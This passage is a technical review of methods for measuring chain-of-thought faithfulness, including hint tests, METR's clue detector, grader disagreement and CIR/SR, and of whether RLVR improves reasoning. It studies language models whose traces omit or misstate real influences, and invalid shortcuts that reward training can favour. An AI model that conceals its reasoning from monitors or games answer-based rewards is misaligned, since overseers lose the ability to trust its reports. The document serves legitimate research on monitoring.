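Other metrics disagree with the hint test. When Zaman and Srivastava applied Tutek and colleagues' unlearning method to traces that didn't mention the hint, it counted at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces it could assess as faithful. But Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning an unrelated sentence changed 45.6% of a 3B Llama model's answers, so a figure of about half could be largely accidental. Zaman and Srivastava also used the dots test, which had ranked 28% of Gemma's factual pairs correctly in their own earlier study. When uncalibrated metrics disagree with the hint test, it is unclear which is wrong.

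Another argument uses faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k hint-following attempts mentions the hint. Under the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava reason that faithful@k would stay flat if the traces were truly unfaithful, so a rise suggests that the model just needed more room. But the measure follows the same arithmetic as pass@k. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, then

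faithful@16 = 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89.

The curve would rise steeply even though 87% of the traces still omitted the hint and none had become more complete. It would stay flat only if the mention rate were near zero, or if the model either always or never mentioned the hint on a given question. The result does show that whether the model omits the professor hint can vary between attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for the metadata hint or for a hint that marks the suggested option with black squares.

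The strongest of the three arguments is an experiment that separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava save one trace written without the hint and one written with it, then mix traces and questions:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | question with hint, original trace) − P(hinted answer | original question, original trace),

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, hinted trace) − P(hinted answer | original question, original trace).

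Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hinted answer has a probability of 5% with the original question and trace. If adding the hint to the question raises it to 35%, the direct effect is 30 points. If pairing the original question with the trace written under the hint raises it to 45% instead, the indirect effect is 40 points. In the experiment, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and task under the professor hint, although none of the traces mentioned the hint. The indirect effect was usually larger than the direct effect for the black squares, while the direct effect dominated for the metadata, which states the answer.

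This shows that a trace can carry a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint, but not that the trace describes that influence accurately. A trace that invents a biological argument for option B and ends "so the answer is B" would also produce an indirect effect, because the model can copy the conclusion.

The dispute is partly about words. A trace that leaves out an influence, such as the "31?" scribbled beside the pens problem, can show causal reliance without being fully faithful. Zaman and Srivastava describe the test as measuring whether a model reports a known influence. A low mention rate suggests that reading traces is an unreliable way to find hidden influences, but it is weak evidence that models ignore what they write.

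### Clues that require written work

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests Anthropic's suggestion that harder tasks would make models write out their reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It then noted that the three hints it had copied from Anthropic were so simple that every model it tested could understand them without writing anything. The models therefore had no need to discuss a hint like "the answer is A".

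METR therefore designed 131 clues, many of which take some work to use. One is a supposed email exchange containing a puzzle about how long a piece of pasta was if a donkey ate 3 inches of it and 8 inches remain. The answer to the main question is 4 more than the puzzle's solution of 11, so it is 15.

To determine when a model had used a clue, the researchers chose mathematics problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without help. They required whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. If the model solved one of these problems with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The researchers also measured how likely the model was to get the answer from the clue without writing out its reasoning. If that probability was 1% or less, they classed the clue as requiring a trace.

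Among 21,272 responses with complex clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning about the clue nor mentioned using it. This count depends on METR's relaxed definition of faithfulness, which a trace meets if it contains every major step of the reasoning or acknowledges the clue. In one of METR's invented examples, the model claims the numbers came from a dream, then works through the clue's arithmetic correctly. That trace passes, but it would fail the strict definition, which requires an acknowledgement. By the strict definition, models weren't reliably faithful even with complex clues.

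Three is also a minimum, because the researchers reviewed only the traces that a judge model had marked as unfaithful. Their review removed the judge's false alarms but couldn't recover unfaithful traces that the judge had passed. The prompt was also rather unnatural. METR wrote it that way because the models otherwise ignored many of the clues.

The result is close to what one would expect, because a model that can't work out a clue without writing has to write something about it. METR adds evidence that the writing was intelligible. But which tasks require writing depends on the model, and there will be fewer of them as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra already does.

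METR also tested whether a reader can tell that a model used a clue even if the trace doesn't admit it. A second model, OpenAI's o3, read each problem and trace without seeing the clue. For comparison, METR included problems that the solving model had solved without a clue. The detector recognized 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't. Models often failed to mention the simplest clues, but the detector's sensitivity to them was still about 99%, because a trace that reaches the right answer without any argument for it reveals the shortcut.

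### Different graders, different rates

Researchers who measure only whether a trace acknowledges a hint must still decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In Zaman and Srivastava's hint experiments, the judge model's labels matched the researchers' own in 80% of cases. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three graders to the same 10,276 traces, in which 12 open-weight models had changed their answers to match a hint.

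The first grader was a set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns and passed the remaining traces to a panel of three language models. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the trace treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The overall rates of acknowledgement were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (The first figure is uncertain, because Young's pattern-only rates for the separate hint types average to about 82%.)

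The gap between the second and third graders depends heavily on the kind of hint.

| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Leaked grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

When the hint was an opinion, 883 traces passed the second grader and failed the third, and only two did the reverse. A typical disagreement might be over a trace that mentions the professor's view, then gives a separate argument for the same option and chooses it. The patterns match the mention, but Sonnet checks whether the trace presents the answer as depending on that view. Sonnet's stricter standard is closer to faithfulness, because the model had switched to the hinted answer in all these cases, so a trace that credits an independent argument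 probably misstates the reason. But Sonnet has to infer dependence from the wording, and Young doesn't claim that any of the graders is correct.

The choice of grader also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 with the second grader, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1, which mentioned hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's experiment, scored 94.8% and 74.8% here. The prompts and model versions also differed, so grading may explain only part of the gap. Still, it is unsafe to compare mention rates from studies that used different graders.

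### Scores that track something else

A diagnostic can also respond to a property that has nothing to do with the mechanism, such as the length of the trace. Suppose an old model writes four steps and a new one writes twenty, and exactly two steps affect the answer in each case. Deleting one step at a time would show that 50% of the old model's steps matter and 10% of the new model's. The new model's reasoning would look far more decorative only because its trace is longer.

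In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) tested their diagnostic on tasks that should score near zero and found a length effect. The diagnostic checks for signs that a model reasons in several steps without being asked to. It compares the model's behavior under a neutral prompt with its behavior under two others, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one asking for the answer alone. The comparison uses six features, including how uncertain the model is about each token and how often it gives the same answer to a reworded question. A positive score means the neutral behavior is closer to the step-by-step behavior than to the answer-only behavior.

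Single-step arithmetic and simple factual questions were the controls, since neither requires a chain of reasoning. In an early set-up, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B scored 2.15 on arithmetic and 1.02 on GSM8K. The researchers had forced the model to skip its reasoning section in the answer-only condition but not in the neutral one. Treating both conditions alike put the scores in the expected order, with 1.17 for arithmetic and 2.37 for GSM8K, but the arithmetic score was still much too high.

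The remaining problem was length, because answer-only responses had about six tokens and several of the features change with the number of tokens. A response could therefore resemble step-by-step reasoning just by being wordy. When Singh and colleagues removed the part of each feature that length could predict, the GSM8K score fell only to 1.87, and seven of the eight control results were no longer significantly above zero. Without the controls, the first set of scores would have looked like a real finding. The adjustment may also remove some real signal, because a problem that needs more reasoning usually needs more words. And with 50 questions per test, a result that isn't significant may still be some way from zero.

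Length also affected one of the diagnostics in Angdembay and colleagues' study. Counting the steps that don't follow from earlier ones seemed to identify some unfaithful traces with right answers. But the share of such steps did no better than chance, and counting all the steps gave the same pattern. The inverted step-removal result remained after a similar adjustment for length.

One metric in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift when the model is prevented from using its trace as it answers. A larger shift should mean that the model depends more on its trace. To check this, the researchers took GPQA questions on which a hint had changed the answer and had four frontier models judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B's traces did in 89.4% of cases, and those of a 14B version of DeepSeek-R1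 did in 54.3%. The metric differed significantly between the two models, but in the wrong direction, with a smaller shift for Qwen. A second metric, which instead blocks the answer's direct access to the question, became unreliable when the model was almost certain of its answer.

Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes at each token, rank the two models in the expected order, and Jia and colleagues use them as their main metrics. The evidence for that choice is thin, because with only two models, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would still have an even chance of ranking them correctly. They also judged the metrics against how often each model mentions the hint. A model can depend heavily on its trace without mentioning the hint, so the metric that failed this test may have measured dependence correctly.

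### Correcting for known errors

If a diagnostic's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct for them. Suppose the diagnostic labels each trace as faithful or not. Sensitivity is now the share of faithful traces that it labels faithful, and specificity is the share of unfaithful traces that it labels unfaithful. The share it reports combines correct labels with false ones:

observed = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

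Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If both rates are 0.7 and the diagnostic labels 45% of a model's traces faithful, the true share is

(0.45 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.4 = 37.5%.

Now suppose that a second model has the same true share, but that the diagnostic's specificity on its traces is only 0.6, perhaps because it writes more fluent justifications. The observed share will be

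0.375 × 0.7 + 0.625 × 0.4 = 51%.

The score has risen by six points without any improvement in faithfulness. Applying the first model's error rates to the second makes the error larger, because the "corrected" share becomes 53%, an apparent gain of almost 16 points. Each model's error rates have to be estimated from known cases for that model.

The same correction can resolve the earlier example, in which editing a written step changed the final answer in 70% of the old version's responses and 60% of the new version's. Suppose for simplicity that the edit never changes the answer when the model doesn't rely on the step. If trials on known cases show that the edit changes the answer in 87.5% of the old version's responses that do rely on the step, and in 75% of the new version's, then the true shares of responses that rely on it are 0.70/0.875 and 0.60/0.75, both 80%. The new version relies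 on its steps as much as the old one did, and the rate fell only because it is better at repairing the mistake.

Correcting for a weak diagnostic makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 0.4 multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. With 400 traces, an observed share of 45% has a standard error of 2.5 points, which grows to about 6 after correction. The diagnostic's error rates are also estimates. If the specificity of 0.7 comes from 100 known unfaithful traces, it has a standard error of 4.6 points, which by itself moves the corrected share by about 7. A difference of 10 points between two models could easily be noise. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero and the corrected share is undefined, regardless of the number of traces.

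Even an excellent diagnostic needs the correction when the behavior it detects is rare. Suppose a model uses a leaked answer in 10 of 1,000 solutions, and METR's detector has the same error rates as in its tests. The detector will flag about 48 solutions, of which 10 used a leaked answer. The correction formula recovers the true share of 1%, but it can't identify which of the flagged solutions those 10 are.

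A corrected share below 0% or above 100% is a useful warning that the measured error rates may not apply to the traces under test. With a specificity of 0.7, a diagnostic should label at least 30% of traces faithful even if none are. If it labels only 20% of them faithful, the corrected share is −25%, and unless the sample is very small, the known cases must differ from the traces under test. A share between 0 and 100% doesn't show that the error rates apply, because rates measured on edited facts or planted hints can be wrong for ordinary mathematics problems and still produce a plausible result.

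## Whether training on correct answers improves the reasoning

Some of RLVR's reported gains come from leaked questions, answer formats or even random rewards, but others persist on new problems and across repeated runs. Researchers disagree about what the remaining gains consist of. A trained model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only be more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce. It may also get more answers right without reasoning any better.

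### Base models catch up over many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per question. They reasoned that if RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained version should solve more problems than the original however many attempts both get.

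An estimate of pass@k from exactly k attempts is noisy, so they drew a larger number of attempts, n, for each question and counted the correct ones, c. The estimate for that question is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. If two of ten attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain neither, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give 67%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

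The trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before RLVR) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results over one training run on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
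| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Yue and colleagues infer that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit the trained model's. On the 2024 AIME, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

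A further argument uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t)),

where T is the number of tokens. The base model found the trained model's solutions about as unsurprising as the most typical of its own, which suggests that it could have written them. This evidence is thin. It comes from two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. In a 1,000-token solution, a single token with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only 1.4%.

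Distillation fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's traces. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than the base model at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR doesn't.

Their data support the claim that RLVR adds little to pass@256 more strongly than the claim that it always lowers it. When they compared six training algorithms, all the trained versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, and three did so on the Omni-MATH test. The clear loss, of 5.2 points or about 43 of 821 test problems, came with longer training.

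The rise in pass@1 on MATH-500 is also partly an artefact. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and note that the models' responses were often badly formatted. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.6% rather than 34.5%, so much of the 40-point gain may come from learning to format answers correctly. This fits the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable, since a few of a base model's 256 attempts will be well formatted anyway.

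### What a falling pass@256 can mean

Under pass@256, a problem that a model solves in 1% of its attempts counts as about 92% solved, because 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92. To distinguish such problems from those the model solves reliably, *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is an average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, weighted by k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For k = 256, about 92% of the weight falls below τ = 0.01. Training that raised a model's success rate on every problem from 5% to 95% would therefore hardly change its pass@256, even though users would notice a great improvement.

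*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation for the falls. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts with no correct answer. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt (0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92). Updates from easier problems also make the model's output less varied, so the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it.

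In Zhou's experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the losses were mainly on problems that the base model solved less than 10% of the time but would probably solve at least once in many attempts. Zhou then added a penalty that kept the trained model close to the base model on any problem the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Over three training runs, this improved both pass@1 and results at large k compared with ordinary RLVR. The loss of rare solutions therefore seems to be an avoidable side effect of training.

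Some problems can become solvable even when the total falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, while the model stopped solving other problems that the base model could solve. But 256 failures don't prove that the base model can't solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, and a new batch of attempts would sometimes succeed without any training. A second experiment in the paper gives better evidence. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

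*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found shifts in both directions. A base model, a distilled version and a version with further reinforcement learning attempted each of 60 AIME problems 640 times. Each model failed some problems that another could solve. However, the limit of 8,192 tokens per response may have cut off some longer solutions.

It is also hard to tell whether training has given a model a new ability or made it more reliable at what it could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution in 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.08% of attempts, and will probably fail all 256 attempts if given that many. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, the model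 will succeed 36% of the time. It can then solve a problem that looked impossible for it without having learned any new kind of step.

### Requiring a valid trace as well

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on 64% of problems.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses by reading the traces for problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Deng and colleagues read a random sample of outputs and found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers.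 So luck doesn't explain most of these successes, but the samples are small.

The standard for a valid trace also matters. Yue and colleagues present a base-model solution to an AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805. Both sums are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73. A lenient reader might pass the trace because the final method is sound, but a strict step check would fail it.

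Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such answers inflate the base models' results at large k. They therefore introduced CoT-Pass@k. If d of n attempts have both a right answer and a trace that the judge approves,

CoT-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

In the earlier example of ten attempts with two right answers, suppose the judge approves only one of the two traces. Pass@5 is still 78%, but CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

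Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it. A distilled 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 judged each trace three times. The base model caught up on plain pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. It was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

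The judge can filter out correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, as one of their examples shows. Each corner of an octagon is red or blue at random, and the problem asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. The base model counts the suitable colourings with zero, one, two, three and four blue corners as 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46. The true counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22. Both lists add up to 115, so the final answer is right although three of the five counts are wrong. This could be a coincidence, since the researchers picked the trace from many attempts. The model might also have remembered the answer, because a related Qwen2.5 model could complete some of the 2024 problems from memory.

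### Why rewarding answers could favour valid traces

Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why RLVR should improve reasoning even though its reward depends only on the answer. Their theorem uses the same quantities as the earlier formula for accuracy: v is the share of valid traces, a is the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and b is the chance that an invalid one does. They assume that a > b and that each group of attempts is large and contains both right and wrong answers.

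The average reward in a group is then the model's accuracy, μ = v·a + (1 − v)·b. Training scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below μ, divided by the standard deviation σ. On average, these scores are

valid trace: (a − μ)/σ = (1 − v)(a − b)/σ,

invalid trace: (b − μ)/σ = −v(a − b)/σ.

Valid traces reach the correct answer more often than invalid ones (a > b), so their average score is positive and that of invalid traces is negative. Training should therefore make valid traces more likely. For example, if half of the traces are valid (v = 0.5), with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the mean reward μ is 0.6 and its standard deviation σ is √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49. A valid trace then scores +0.61 on average and an invalid one −0.61.

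Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for instance if a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers. They also note that the theorem covers the training questions and doesn't guarantee improvement on others.

The assumption may hold at the start of training and fail later, because the theorem averages over all invalid traces. Suppose, in the same example, that a tenth of all responses use an invalid shortcut that always gives the right answer, and that the other invalid traces succeed one time in eight. The average b is still 0.3, but the shortcut scores (1 − 0.6)/0.49 = +0.82, more than the average valid trace. As training removes the invalid traces that fail, the shortcut becomes a larger share of the invalid traces, and b rises. If nearly all the failing invalid traces disappear, b will exceed 0.9 and training will favour the shortcut over valid reasoning.

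Wen and colleagues instead expect b to fall during training. In their training run, the judge approved a steadily rising share of the reasoning traces that led to correct answers, which supports their prediction. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of the responses.

*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports less favourable results for models that handle images and text. RLVR raised average accuracy over five benchmarks, but the share of responses with both a right answer and reasoning consistent with it didn't change, so the extra right answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. A reward that also ranked correct responses by their reasoning raised that share to 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary RLVR.

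### An audit of the judge

CoT-Pass@k is informative only if the judge detects bad reasoning behind a right answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested this with 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. Each solution was also edited in four different ways. Three judges graded the original and each edited version three times under Wen and colleagues' instructions, and each judge's majority verdict counted. The table gives the share of solutions each judge accepted. R1-distill is the judge that Wen and colleagues used.

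| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number in the middle changed | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the trace removed | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed wherever it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of the trace had no measurable effect on any judge. Changing the final answer had a large effect on V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, but they became more lenient again when the same wrong number appeared throughout the trace. Their verdicts therefore depended mostly on whether the trace agreed with the answer. Sun and colleagues found a similar bias in judges that confirmed answers, and Taşaltı and colleagues also show how it affects a published metric.

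A single wrong number in a long solution may not matter. Most of these solutions ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and the changed number could be in a side calculation that no later step used, in which case a reasonable judge might treat it as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't check by hand whether later steps depended on the changed numbers, so they can't rule this out for individual solutions.

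They reply that the objection can't explain the last row. Changing the answer everywhere corrupts more of the trace than changing it once, yet V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted the more corrupted traces more often. This is a good reply for those two judges, but it doesn't settle the matter for R1-distill, the judge that Wen and colleagues used, which shows the opposite pattern. The third row supports them better, because a missing quarter of the argument is hard to dismiss as a slip, and R1-distill's acceptance fell by only 3 points. Even so, some of these traces may have reached their answer before the cut and spent the rest checking it.

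The audit also measured how much the judge changes the score. For four Qwen2.5 models, pass@64 exceeded CoT-Pass@64 by 19.7 points on average. For newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, the gap was 4.1 points, and for one of them it was exactly zero on all four benchmarks. The main judge approved 61.6% of the older models' right answers and 94.8% of the newer models'. Because the judge overlooks errors, we can't tell from these results whether the newer models reason better or write flawed traces that look more convincing.

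At large k, a judge's mistakes also accumulate, since a question counts as solved if the judge approves even one trace. Suppose that all the right answers to a question come from invalid traces, and that the judge wrongly approves 5% of them. If a base model gets 5 right answers in 1,024 attempts, the chance that the judge approves at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If a trained model gets 500 right answers, the chance is almost 100%. An imperfect judge therefore tends to favour the model with more right answers, which could explain part of the gap that Wen and colleagues found. They also reported results that required approval on all three readings, but this helps only if the judge's mistakes vary from one reading to the next.

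The audit weakens their evidence but doesn't overturn it. It used small errors planted in long traces from newer models, whereas errors in the older base model's traces can be much cruder, as in the octagon example. The judges did reject more than a third of the right answers from Qwen2.5 models. To find out how many of those rejections were correct, someone would have to compare a sample of them with expert labels.

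Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks for any metric that relies on a judge. Its developers should publish how the judge responds to planted errors, including traces with corrupted reasoning and a correct final answer. They should also report the metric beside the plain version without a judge, under more than one token limit and with the model's extended reasoning both on and off. On the 2026 AIME in English, raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 increased pass@64 from 40.0% to 96.7%, while the gap between the two metrics stayed at zero.

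### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Even a perfect judge would approve the recalled answer to the pens problem, because its steps are valid. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore test whether RLVR makes a model rely on what it writes. Their main measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is a truncation test like those in the earlier section on editing traces. They cut the trace after each token, force the model to answer, and record the probability of the answer it gave with the full trace. For a trace of T tokens,

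CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where p_k is that probability after the first k tokens and p_T is the probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For two yes/no probabilities,

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, JS is at most 1.

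The table shows an invented example for the pens problem, with cuts at four points rather than after every token. One model calculates the answer as it writes, and the other has memorized it.

| Trace up to the cut | Calculating: P(31) | Calculating: JS | Remembering: P(31) | Remembering: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 3 × 12 = 36. | 0.2 | 0.397 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 | 0.6 | 0.091 | 0.9 | 0 |
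| 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31. | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The calculating model's CIR is (0.531 + 0.397 + 0.091 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.25 and the remembering model's is about 0.004, so CIR can distinguish between two traces with identical text.

CIR also depends on where in the trace a calculation occurs, even if the answer relies on it equally wherever it occurs. Suppose one calculation raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9. If the model does it a tenth of the way through and spends the rest of the trace checking, CIR is about 0.05. If the model opens with generalities and does the same calculation nine-tenths of the way through, CIR is about 0.48.

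The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether the trace contains enough information to determine an answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the trace. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then uses the trace to produce an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace that reads "multiply the boxes by the pens and subtract the broken ones" would score 0 because it lacks the question's numbers, while "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5" would score 1 because it includes them.

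SR doesn't measure causal reliance, since the recalled answer would score 1. *CRoS* (2026), a later proposal for rewarding causal reliance, also points out that SR doesn't measure it. SR doesn't measure step validity either, because the response with cancelling errors leads to 31 with or without the question.

### What happened to reliance during training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems such as small sudokus, ciphers, matrix operations and geometry. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means cutting the trace short hardly changed the answer.

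On some tasks, the trace had almost disappeared. The prompt showed the expected format with the placeholder "reasoning process here", and on futoshiki, a number puzzle, one model ended up copying those words as its entire trace. On matrix problems, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans without intermediate results.

These figures support the title's claim that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model relies on its reasoning. Neither measure fell on a majority of tasks, so the figures don't show that RLVR usually reduces that reliance. Both measures tended to rise when accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Tasks that began with low scores generally ended with low scores.

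To check what low scores meant, the researchers trained separate models to answer directly, without writing a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces finished 5.3 points less accurate on average than the direct-answer models. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points more accurate. This comparison supports the two measures independently, because it doesn't depend on truncation or on a second model's reading of the trace. It also suggests that outcome rewards sometimes leave the trace unused because a model that can learn a task without a trace earns no extra reward for using one.

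*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals and concludes that RLVR improved behaviour by changing the final output distribution, without changing how models internally represent arithmetic errors. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view, but it concerns only one kind of internal representation.

### Training the model to use its trace

Yu and colleagues tried two fixes. The first was to fine-tune the model on a few good traces before RLVR. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had o3-mini write step-by-step solutions. They trained the model on the reasoning without the final answers, so that it would learn how to work through a problem. The table gives approximate results after RLVR.

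| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets. Rewarding answers therefore need not lead to low reliance. The model had probably rarely produced useful traces for these tasks, so RLVR had few to reinforce.

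The second repair needs no expert traces. It adds one of the measures to the usual reward:

reward = correct + β·CIR, or reward = correct + α·SR.

Calculating CIR from ten cuts per trace, instead of at every token, saved computation. With weights of 1, each added reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other measure too, while final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary RLVR. On tasks where the model began with almost no right answers, the added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy.

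A measure becomes harder to trust once a model trains on it. A model could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, so Yu and colleagues also scored the traces with a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. Similarly, a model could raise CIR by delaying its calculation, but the accompanying rise in SR is reassuring because delay alone wouldn't make a trace more complete. A stronger check would be to edit the trained models' written steps and see whether their answers change as predicted.

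### How far the results on reliance extend

The experiments used four small models, three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion. None had learned to write long traces before, and training limited their reasoning to 1,024 tokens. Most of the tasks were puzzles, and many were simple enough for a model to learn to answer directly. In the 7B model, SR generally rose during training, although CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

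The result was different for harder mathematics. When Yu and colleagues ran the same training on the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding right answers seems to have made the model rely more on the trace for problems it couldn't easily solve without writing out its reasoning. This is a single dataset, but its problems are closer than the puzzles are to the competition problems in the pass@k dispute.

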